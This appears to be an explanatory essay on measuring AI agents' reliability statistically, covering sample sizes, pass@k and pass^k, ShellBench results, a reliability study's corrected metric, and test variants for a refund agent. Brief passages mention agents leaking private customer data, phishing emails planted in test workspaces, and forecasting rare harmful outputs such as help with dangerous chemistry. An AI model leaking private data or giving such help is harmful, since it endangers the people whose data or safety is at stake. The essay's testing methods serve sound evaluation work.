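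Take an agent that always solves a third of the cases, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Its success rate is 50%, with $\sigma_b^2 = 1/6$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/12$. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance above, comes out as follows:

| Cases | Attempts per case | Total attempts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
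| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

A thousand attempts cut the error by more than two-thirds, to 1.6 points, if each is on a new case, but by less than a fifth if they repeat the same cases. Treating the repeated attempts as independent would also give 1.6 points, which understates the error. To avoid this, both Miller and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) first average the attempts on each case and then calculate the error from those averages.

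Repeated attempts help more for some systems and tasks than for others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. That figure applies to reruns of the same 32 combinations, and scores on a new set would also vary because the cases differ. Attempts varied more in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, where differences between scenarios accounted for only 27% to 31% of the variance in task completion. At a share of 30%, five attempts per scenario would cut the standard error by about a third compared with one attempt.

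Even then, a new case is worth more than a repeat if both cost the same. Repeats make sense when cases are expensive to prepare. If preparing a case costs $c_1$ and running and grading an attempt costs $c_2$, the most economical number of attempts per case is about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} .$$

If each case costs 5 dollars and each attempt costs 10 cents, the agent in the table should get five attempts at each case. A tester also needs repeated attempts to estimate pass^k, the chance that the agent gets the same email right in all k attempts.

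Some testers try to remove run-to-run noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the system will also run at that temperature. Suppose the chance of a right answer to a true-or-false question is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-case variance disappears, but the between-case variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total variance for a single attempt is unchanged.

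Whether differences between cases count as uncertainty depends on the claim. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. In the example with 100 cases and ten attempts, the standard error is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.2 points for generalized accuracy. The shop needs generalized accuracy because next month's customers will send different emails from those in the test.

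### Noise in comparisons between systems

Run-to-run noise can also be larger than the differences between two systems. In *ClawBench* (2026), the open-source agent project OpenClaw ran several models three times on each of 40 tasks. It attributed 47.3% of the variance in scores to noise between runs and the other 52.7% to differences between models. On 21 of the 40 tasks, the noise was at least as large as the differences between models.

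The true share of noise was probably higher, because OpenClaw measured the differences between models from averages of three runs, which still contain a third of the noise in a single run. Subtracting that remaining noise from the differences would raise the noise share to about 56%. OpenClaw then released 19 of the tasks as a less noisy benchmark, but it chose them partly because their average exactly reproduced its existing ranking of eight models. Their agreement with that ranking is therefore not evidence that the ranking is right.

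A better way to reduce noise is to test both systems on the same cases. Suppose two refund agents answer the same 1,000 emails. One fails on 10 and the other on 25, including eight that both get wrong. The comparison then depends on the 19 emails that only one agent got wrong, which split 2 to 17. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Treating the same scores as results from separate samples would raise that chance to about one in a hundred, making the evidence look much weaker. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra attempts.

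### Cases that fail together

The zero-failure rule assumes that the test emails are independent. But if a faulty batch of kettles prompts ten similar complaints, an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle them all correctly. If the shop's 300 test emails came from 30 such incidents, and the replies within an incident always succeeded or failed together, a test with no failures would count as only 30 cases and would support a success rate of 90% rather than 99%.

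Usually the cases in a group are alike without being identical. Survey statisticians multiply the variance by a design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per group and $\rho$ the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. For the small mathematics model in the test, $\rho$ was about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

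The measured effect was even larger. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The difference was this large partly because the 100-template sample used up much of a limited pool of templates, so its scores varied less than the formula predicts. Ordinary 95% intervals ignored the grouping and were equally wide in both cases. With ten templates, they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

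An evaluator can correct for grouping after the test by calculating clustered standard errors, which Miller found to be up to three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading benchmark with several questions per passage. This works poorly with few groups, because two or three incidents are too few to estimate how much incidents differ. Qiu instead took $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions and used it to widen the intervals, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. The shop could likewise estimate $\rho$ from last year's emails and widen its intervals to match.

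The loss of information depends on how alike the cases are. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, tasks from the same code repository resembled each other much less, with a typical $\rho$ of 0.034, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

METR has to deal with all these levels when it measures time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that a model succeeds half the time. Its suite in March 2026 had about 230 tasks in about 80 families. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, and calculates its intervals by resampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts. The intervals often extend from half the estimate to double it. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about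 7, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which the model did very well.

### Stopping early and choosing a winner

The vendor has to fix the number of emails in the zero-failure rule before the test. Suppose it plans to test 299, but extends the test to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second. Each of these tests is valid on its own, but together they give an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%.

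If the vendor can keep testing indefinitely and report only the latest clean run, every agent with a success rate above zero will eventually pass. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time takes about 1,900 emails on average to produce 299 correct replies in a row. The vendor's report of 299 successes would be true, but the shop couldn't interpret it without knowing about the other 1,600 emails.

A shop that wants to check the results twice can split the 5% chance of error between the checks, for example by allowing 2.5% at each. The first check then requires 368 emails without a failure. Stopping at the first failure is harmless if the shop has decided to reject any agent that fails once, and it saves money on poor agents, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will fail after ten emails on average.

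Picking the best of many systems creates the same problem. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions of an agent on 100 separate emails each, and every version has a true success rate of 95%. The top-scoring version will score about 98.6% on average, although it's no better than the rest. If the true rate is 99% and each version gets 299 emails, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 makes no mistakes.

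The simplest remedy is to test the winning version again on fresh emails. Testing the 20 versions on 299 emails each and then the winner on another 299 takes 6,279 attempts. Alternatively, the vendor can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement to 597 clean emails for each version, or 11,940 attempts in all. The shop can insist on either remedy only if the vendor says how many versions it tried, so the shop is better off running the final test itself, on emails the vendor has never seen.

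### Borrowing evidence from other cases

A test of 299 emails may include only five about gift cards. If the agent gets three of them right, the raw rate is 60%, but a sample of five is too small to trust. A hierarchical model treats the success rates of different kinds of email as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the results. Suppose the other kinds suggest an average of 97%, held with the weight of 50 emails. The estimate for gift cards is then

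$$\frac{0.97 \times 50 + 3}{50 + 5} = 93.6\% .$$

If the agent then got only 300 of 500 gift-card emails right, the estimate would fall to 63%, because the direct evidence would outweigh the borrowed evidence.

Borrowing makes estimates steadier when the kinds of email are similar. It's risky when the system is especially weak on one kind, because the model initially pulls that kind's poor result towards the good ones. If a policy has known exceptions, the shop should test those exceptions directly.

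AISI's software framework HiBayES fits hierarchical models with Bayesian methods. NIST's report applies a related technique, generalized linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These mixed models jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. NIST found that they produced scores similar to those from plain averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They require extra assumptions about how difficulties and abilities combine, some of which an evaluator can check against the data.

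Such models also show where further testing would help. Systems in NIST's sample averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about tables, they tended to answer the same question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical validity, the questions differed less, but answers to the same question varied more. Repeating questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic problems than for the table problems, while adding new questions would improve it more for the table problems.

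A Bayesian analysis can also use evidence from before the test. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it with each result. If the prior gives all rates equal probability, the shop needs 298 clean emails to be 95% sure that the rate exceeds 99%, almost the same as before. If earlier tests of a nearly identical agent justify counting another 200 clean emails in the prior, the shop needs only 98 new ones.

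It is hard to decide how much weight to give the earlier evidence. A vendor could give the prior the weight of 290 emails and then test only eight. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior so that the test results determine the interval, and they warn that an informative prior gives accurate intervals only if it matches reality. A new model in the agent might handle plain returns as the old one did but make entirely different mistakes on gift cards.

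### Failure rates too low to test

The worst error the shop imagined was sending its whole customer list to a stranger, which it could tolerate less than once in 250,000 emails. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the error is that rare takes about 750,000 attempts in which it never happens. At ten cents each, the attempts would cost 75,000 dollars, and a program could check every outgoing message for the list. Finding 750,000 different emails that resemble the shop's real mail would be much harder.

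Testing is an impractical way to demonstrate the very low failure rates required in aviation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies together would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

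Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six real programs. For one program, it predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. But as a program improves, its remaining faults take longer to appear, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separate backups, because at such low rates no experiment can show that the backups fail independently.

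They allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. An email agent has some of this advantage because the shop can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for customers to write.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the success rate and sees $n$ successes without a failure. The probability that the next $n$ attempts will also all succeed is

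$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} ,$$

or about one half. After 299 clean emails, the shop can expect another 299 with even odds. Without other evidence, a clean record supports confidence over a period much shorter than the record itself. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Safety standards accept the point too: according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

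Bayesians reply that engineers do have other evidence, such as the design of the system. Suppose the shop's harness is meant to make it impossible for the agent to read the customer list, and an engineer gives a 50% chance that it does. Assume that a flawed harness leaks the list once in 1,000 emails. After 3,000 emails without a leak, the probability that the harness has no flaw rises to 95%. About 5,500 emails without a leak would bring the expected leak rate below one in 250,000, and that is less than a hundredth of the testing that the zero-failure rule requires.

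Nearly all of this reduction in testing comes from the assumption about how often a flawed harness would leak. If it leaked once in 100,000 emails, which is still too often for the shop, the same 3,000 clean emails would raise the engineer's confidence only from 50% to 51%. Prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, but when failures are very rare, most of the confidence has to come from that evidence. The shop would therefore learn more by inspecting the harness than by sending it more emails.

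### Forecasting rare failures

A passed test normally doesn't record how close the agent came to failing. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures that a small test would probably miss. For each input, they estimate the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows as they include more inputs, and extrapolate the trend to the number of inputs the model will receive in use.

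Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest of 100 emails has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If this highest chance keeps growing tenfold each time the number of emails does, the riskiest of a million emails will have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a leak. The shop would have good reason to expect a leak, even though the agent might well have answered all 1,000 test emails without one.

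Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts held up for up to a thousand times more inputs than the sample contained, on behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry. The method needs more than a record of passes and failures, because the tester has to estimate very small probabilities, either from the model's word probabilities or from very many attempts. Estimating them is harder for an agent that takes dozens of steps than for a model that writes one answer.

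The extrapolation also assumes that the worst inputs the agent meets in use will follow the same pattern as the worst inputs in the sample. If the agent leaks the list only when an email contains a certain kind of attachment, and no email in the sample has one, the trend in the sample won't predict the leak. A reassuring forecast therefore can't establish a failure rate of one in 250,000, though an alarming one is still a good reason not to deploy the agent.

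## Does the system succeed every time on the same case?

Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. One customer then gets money that another in the same position does not, which harms the airline's reputation and may expose it to legal claims. Testing thousands of requests once each can't reveal this problem, because a single failure doesn't show whether the agent always fails on that request or only sometimes. To find out, the tester has to give the agent the same request more than once.

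### At least once, or every time

Evaluators summarise repeated attempts with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts on a case succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Both are averages over cases. If a single attempt at case $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of other attempts, then over $N$ cases

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k .$$

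For $k=1$, both equal the ordinary success rate. As $k$ grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

Chen and colleagues gave the standard method of estimating pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). One working program among many attempts can be enough for a programmer, because tests can pick it out. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. A customer gets only one answer, so an agent that is right on only some attempts will give some customers a wrong answer.

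Suppose the refund agent answers one email ten times and gets it right six times. It is tempting to put 0.6 into the formulas for $k=3$, which gives a pass^3 of 21.6% and a pass@3 of 93.6%. On average, this method makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low, because a lucky sample raises $p^k$ by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The better method is to count groups of attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. In 20 of them all three are right, and in four all three are wrong, so the estimates are 16.7% and 96.7%. In general, with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts,

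$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} ,$$

where $\binom{a}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $a$, and is zero if $a$ is smaller than $k$. Each group of $k$ attempts is a fair trial of $k$ attempts, so these estimates are right on average. The tester calculates them for each case and then averages over the cases.

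A few repeats give little evidence of how reliably an agent handles a particular email. An agent that gets an email right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of getting it right three times in a row. The zero-failure rule requires 299 correct repeats in a row on one email to show that the agent handles it correctly at least 99% of the time.

### Two agents that are right 60% of the time

Consider an agent that always solves the same 60% of emails and never solves the rest, and another that has a 60% chance on every email:

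| | Always solves the same 60% | Has a 60% chance on each email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| All three attempts succeed (pass^3) | 60% | 21.6% |
| At least one of three succeeds (pass@3) | 60% | 93.6% |

These are the extremes. For any system with success rate $R$, pass^k lies between $R^k$ and $R$, and pass@k lies between $R$ and $1-(1-R)^k$.

By the shop's earlier figures, a correct reply saves 5 dollars and a wrong one costs 100. As with the gift-card agent, the shop can have staff handle the emails that the predictable agent gets wrong, for an average gain of 3 dollars per email across all its mail. With the erratic agent, the shop loses an average of 37 dollars per email, whichever emails the agent gets.

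The shop can divide the work only if it can recognise the difficult emails before the agent answers them. Repeated attempts show that the failures recur, but someone still has to find out what the emails behind them have in common. Recurring failures make this easier, because a programmer can reproduce them and check whether a repair worked.

If the shop could check replies cheaply and without error, it would prefer the erratic agent, because retries would help only that agent.

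The difference between such agents shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%. For an agent that is correct 99% of the time, pass^3 is between 97% and 99%. But over 100 attempts at the same email, the lower limit falls to 37%.

### A hundred everyday tasks, three times each

In November 2026, Koc, Washikar and colleagues measured repeated success on a large scale in *ShellBench*. They started from 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research, and used a computer to group similar requests. A language model checked the 250 largest groups, kept 233 and described a typical scenario for each. Developers built 100 tasks from such scenarios, for example choosing a restaurant from conflicting records.

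Each task gives the agent a workspace of emails, calendars, receipts and other files. The median workspace has 188 files, some of them out of date, and some workspaces include phishing emails. Two people had to accept each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion for that task, including safety criteria such as not revealing private information. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the tasks, and programs graded the other 10.

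Twelve models ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. They attempted each task three times at each level. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash couldn't run properly in the Hermes harness without changes to it, so the test covered the other 59 combinations of model and harness, with 53,100 attempts in all. The table averages each model's results over harnesses and effort levels. Its last column shows how often all three attempts would succeed if the model had the same chance of success on every task.

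| Model | Success rate | Lowest and highest harness | All three succeed | If all tasks were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.5% | 55.4–65.3% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 61.9% | 60.0–65.3% | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 61.4% | 53.2–64.7% | 45.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58.7% | 54.1–63.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 47.4% | 38.1–56.0% | 26.0% | 10.6% |
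| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 47.0% | 45.1–49.3% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 39.7% | 37.4–42.4% | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 39.7% | 34.1–43.8% | 19.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 37.9% | 35.9–41.9% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 35.4% | 30.2–39.2% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 21.1% | 18.2–23.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
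| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 15.1–21.3% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

These success rates don't show how often the models would satisfy ordinary users. The mix of tasks doesn't match the mix of real requests, and the developers considered difficulty when reviewing tasks, using trial runs of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Higher effort settings usually improved results, but the gains varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest setting to 48.9% at its highest, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 60.1% to 64.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

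### What three attempts reveal

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time, and in all three 48.8% of the time. Together with its success rate of 62.5%, these figures determine how often it succeeded exactly once or twice:

| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If all tasks were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
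| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra is therefore more like the agent that always solves the same emails than the one with an equal chance on each. Its three attempts gave mixed results only 26% of the time, compared with 70% if it had an equal chance on every case. Two-thirds of its failures came in groups where all three attempts failed. After one failed attempt, at least one of two more succeeded only 34% of the time, compared with 86% under equal chances. Differences between harnesses and effort levels explain little of this, since on their own they would raise the expected rate of three successes only from 24.4% to about 25%.

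But three attempts aren't enough to show how many tasks Astra solves with near certainty. Its results would fit exactly if it always solved 42% of the tasks, never solved 22%, and had a 56% chance on each of the rest. They would fit almost as well if its chance of success varied smoothly across tasks, following a beta distribution. In the first case, Astra would succeed in all of ten attempts on 43% of tasks and in all of 100 attempts on 42%, while in the second those shares would be about 37% and 22%. So a buyer can't use pass^3 to work out how many tasks Astra would solve 100 times in a row.

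Models differ in how likely they are to repeat a success. After one success, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both other attempts 78% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 36% of the time. Requiring success in every attempt can also change how two models rank. Muse Wonder Full had a slightly higher success rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus succeeded in all three attempts more often (29.4% against 26.0%). With only 100 tasks, that difference could be luck.

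A system's average success rate can stay nearly the same across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks change, because when some tasks go from success to failure, others usually go from failure to success. Koc and colleagues calculated separate success rates for the first, second and third attempts in each combination of model and harness. The median standard deviation between the three rates was only 2.0 points. A vendor who runs a whole benchmark three times and gets nearly the same score therefore hasn't shown that the agent gets the same result each time on the same case.

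### The same model in different harnesses

The five harnesses had similar success rates when averaged over the 11 models that ran in all of them. OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex averaged between 45.0% and 45.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 42.9%. OpenClaw came first by a hundredth of a percentage point, and several of ShellBench's designers also maintain it, so its first place is not evidence that it is better than the others.

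Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation between combinations of model and harness to the model, 0.36% to the harness, and the remaining 4.0% to particular pairings and chance. The model's share is so large partly because the test includes both very weak and very strong models. Among the five best models, the model accounts for 65.6% of the variation and the harness 16.5%.

For a buyer choosing between two strong models, which one performs better may depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scores 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code. The harness can affect repeated success more than success on single attempts. Astra's success rate is 9.3 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code (64.7% versus 55.4%), but the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all three attempts is 17 points higher (54.7% versus 37.7%).

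Some of these differences may come from faults that have little to do with the model's skill. Muse Wonder Full's success rate was 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its attempts failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues take to mean that the agent left no files to grade. Changing the harness changes the prompt, the tools and the software at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them caused a difference.

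Cost varied more than success. Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, although its success rate was higher in Pi. GPT-6.1 Sol cost an average of $0.19 per attempt across harnesses and Astra $1.10, so three attempts with Sol cost about half as much as one with Astra. Making several attempts with Sol is useful mainly to users who can recognise a good answer.

### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

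The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues appeared in its final form at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and measures reliability with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
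| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

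The agents attempted each task five times, using tasks from two benchmarks. From GAIA came 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The other 26 tasks were airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which originally had 50 of them, but other researchers found errors in 24.

As in the first version, reliability improved less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker includes none of the models in ShellBench, so it can't show whether the newest models continue this pattern.

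The first version of the study, from February 2026, contained a mistake in its measure of outcome consistency. For a task with observed success rate $\hat p$ in $K$ attempts, the formula was

$$1-\frac{s^2}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)} ,$$

where $s^2$ is the usual sample variance, with $K-1$ in the denominator. For results that are either success or failure, $s^2$ always equals $\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$. With five attempts, the fraction is therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and the score is −0.25, which the program replaced with zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses

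$$(2\hat p-1)^2 ,$$

which gives 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three.

The score is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that two attempts at the same task end differently, which is about $\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1-C}{2}$, where $C$ is the average consistency score. The three most accurate agents on the tracker are right about 80% of the time and score between 0.81 and 0.87, so two of their attempts end differently 8% to 12% of the time. An agent that is right half the time scores 0.55, so two of its attempts end differently 28% of the time.

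An agent can score high for consistency and still fail most of the time. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds in only 16.7% of attempts but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, above an agent that succeeds in 66.5%, because repeated failure counts as consistent. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found small models to be at least as consistent as large ones, although they suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Repeated failure doesn't raise pass^k, and the strongest models in ShellBench scored far higher on that measure than the weakest.

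How much reliability seems to have improved compared with accuracy also depends on how the overall reliability score combines its parts. On the tracker, robustness is 0.92 for the agent with the lowest overall score and 0.94 for the agent with the highest, so a third of the score had almost no room to improve. Predictability nearly doubles between the same two agents, from 0.43 to 0.84. The tracker therefore supports the claim that accurate agents still contradict themselves on about one task in ten better than it supports the claim that reliability in general has hardly improved.

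On PREreview, a site where researchers review papers before journals publish them, a reviewer of the February version objects to giving the parts equal weight. A bank might care much more about broken rules than about varying costs, while users of a research assistant might care more about costs. The reviewer also suspects that some metrics measure nearly the same thing, so the overall score may count it twice. The reviewer objects to the evidence too, because both benchmarks are general, the agents reported their own confidence, and a language model judged how harmful their mistakes were.

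Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one harness per benchmark. This could matter a lot, since changing the harness on ShellBench moved Astra's rate of three successes in a row by 17 points. Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable system will be reliable anyway. They say this is true of a system that never fails, but current models fall far short of that.

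Consistency isn't always desirable either. An agent that helps people brainstorm should produce different ideas on different days, and a programming agent may find a better solution by trying a new approach. The refund agent can vary its wording and the order in which it looks things up, as long as it pays the same amount each time.

### Why the same email can end differently

Language models usually generate text by sampling each token at random from probabilities that the model assigns. A small difference early in an agent's work can lead to a large one later. For example, the refund agent may look up the rules for damaged goods if it first writes that the kettle "arrived broken", but the rules for plain returns if it first writes that the customer "returned" the kettle.

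Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, but the results can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 has no effect either. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

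Companies that run language models process many users' requests together. Rabanser and colleagues, citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, note that the number of requests in a batch can slightly change the model's calculations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is more probable, so the same email may get a different reply at a busy hour. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could to isolate such effects. But reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the results for those models still include variation from ordinary sampling.

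The agent's surroundings change too. A website may be down, a search engine may return different pages, or an order database may respond too slowly. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' use of time and money varied more on GAIA, where they browse the open web, than in the closed simulation of τ-bench. Sometimes the grader also gives different results for the same work. In a separate ShellBench check, the grading model assessed 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

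The shop can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. First, it can grade the same reply several times to measure how much the grader varies. Next, it can run the agent repeatedly on a frozen copy of the order database, restoring the copy after each attempt so that the agent doesn't find a refund it has already paid. Any variation beyond the grader's comes from the model, the harness or the servers. Finally, the shop can run the same emails with the live database to measure how much more variation the surroundings add.

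The repeats with the live database should take place on different days and at different hours. Five attempts within a minute aren't independent, because they may all succeed while every tool happens to be working or all fail because of the same outage. A pass^5 from that minute is weak evidence of what customers will experience over a month.

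## Does it still succeed when the case is varied?

Customers send the refund agent the same request in different words, with different names, prices and attachments. An agent that answers one email correctly a hundred times in a row may still fail when a customer phrases the request differently. To find such failures, testers change test cases in ways that have a known effect on the correct answer.

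### Variants of one refund request

Suppose the shop receives this email on 21 September: "On 1 September I bought a kettle for €45 and a toaster for €30 (order 1182). I haven't opened the kettle and would like to return it. Anna Berg." The shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days of purchase, so the agent should pay €45. A tester could change the case in many ways:

| Change | Example | Right outcome |
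| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | "Kettle's still sealed, don't need it. Money back please? Order 1182, Anna Berg" | Pay €45 |
| Reordering | The order record lists the toaster first | Pay €45 |
| Another name | The customer is called Omar Haddad | Pay €45 |
| Another number | The kettle cost €60 | Pay €60 |
| Irrelevant addition | The customer adds that the toaster works well | Pay €45 |
| File format | The database returns the order as XML instead of JSON, two common data formats | Pay €45 |
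| Tool fault | The first order lookup times out | Look again, then pay €45 |
| Late request | The customer bought the kettle on 1 August | Decline |
| Opened goods | "I've used the kettle twice" | Decline |

The last two rows change a fact that matters, and only they would expose an agent that grants every request.

It's easy to change the task by accident when rewording a case. Replacing "I haven't opened the kettle" with "I haven't used the kettle" changes the meaning, because a customer who hasn't used the kettle may still have opened the box. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against this when they reworded benchmark questions for *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new versions, and a filter removed those that were nearly copies. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each version asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked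 that the old and new wordings implied each other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, agreement that both questions asked the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across benchmarks, so a few faulty variants had probably got through.

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes to an agent's instructions from changes to its environment. They reworded instructions, translated them into another language and back, and inserted irrelevant text. They changed the environment by renaming variables in a code repository, reordering database columns, changing date formats and adding decoy tools. They report that agents that coped well with altered instructions were often brittle when the structure of the task changed.

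Some of these changes made the task harder, though. In one, the agent had to retrieve the description of a software fault from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. An agent that fails this version may be able to repair the fault but unable to use the tracker. That failure matters if the agent will have to use a tracker in its work, but it doesn't show that the agent is sensitive to trivial details.

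### Testing without an answer key

Variants can reveal mistakes even if nobody knows the right answers. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. They specify how the answers to two related cases should compare, run both, and look for pairs that break the rule. If $f(x)$ is the sum that the agent pays in response to email $x$, some possible rules are:

- Rewording the email leaves $f(x)$ unchanged.
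- Doubling every price in the order doubles $f(x)$.
- Returning two items in one email brings the same total as returning them in two emails.

Each rule has to follow from the policy. If the shop deducts a flat €5 for postage from every refund, the second and third rules are false.

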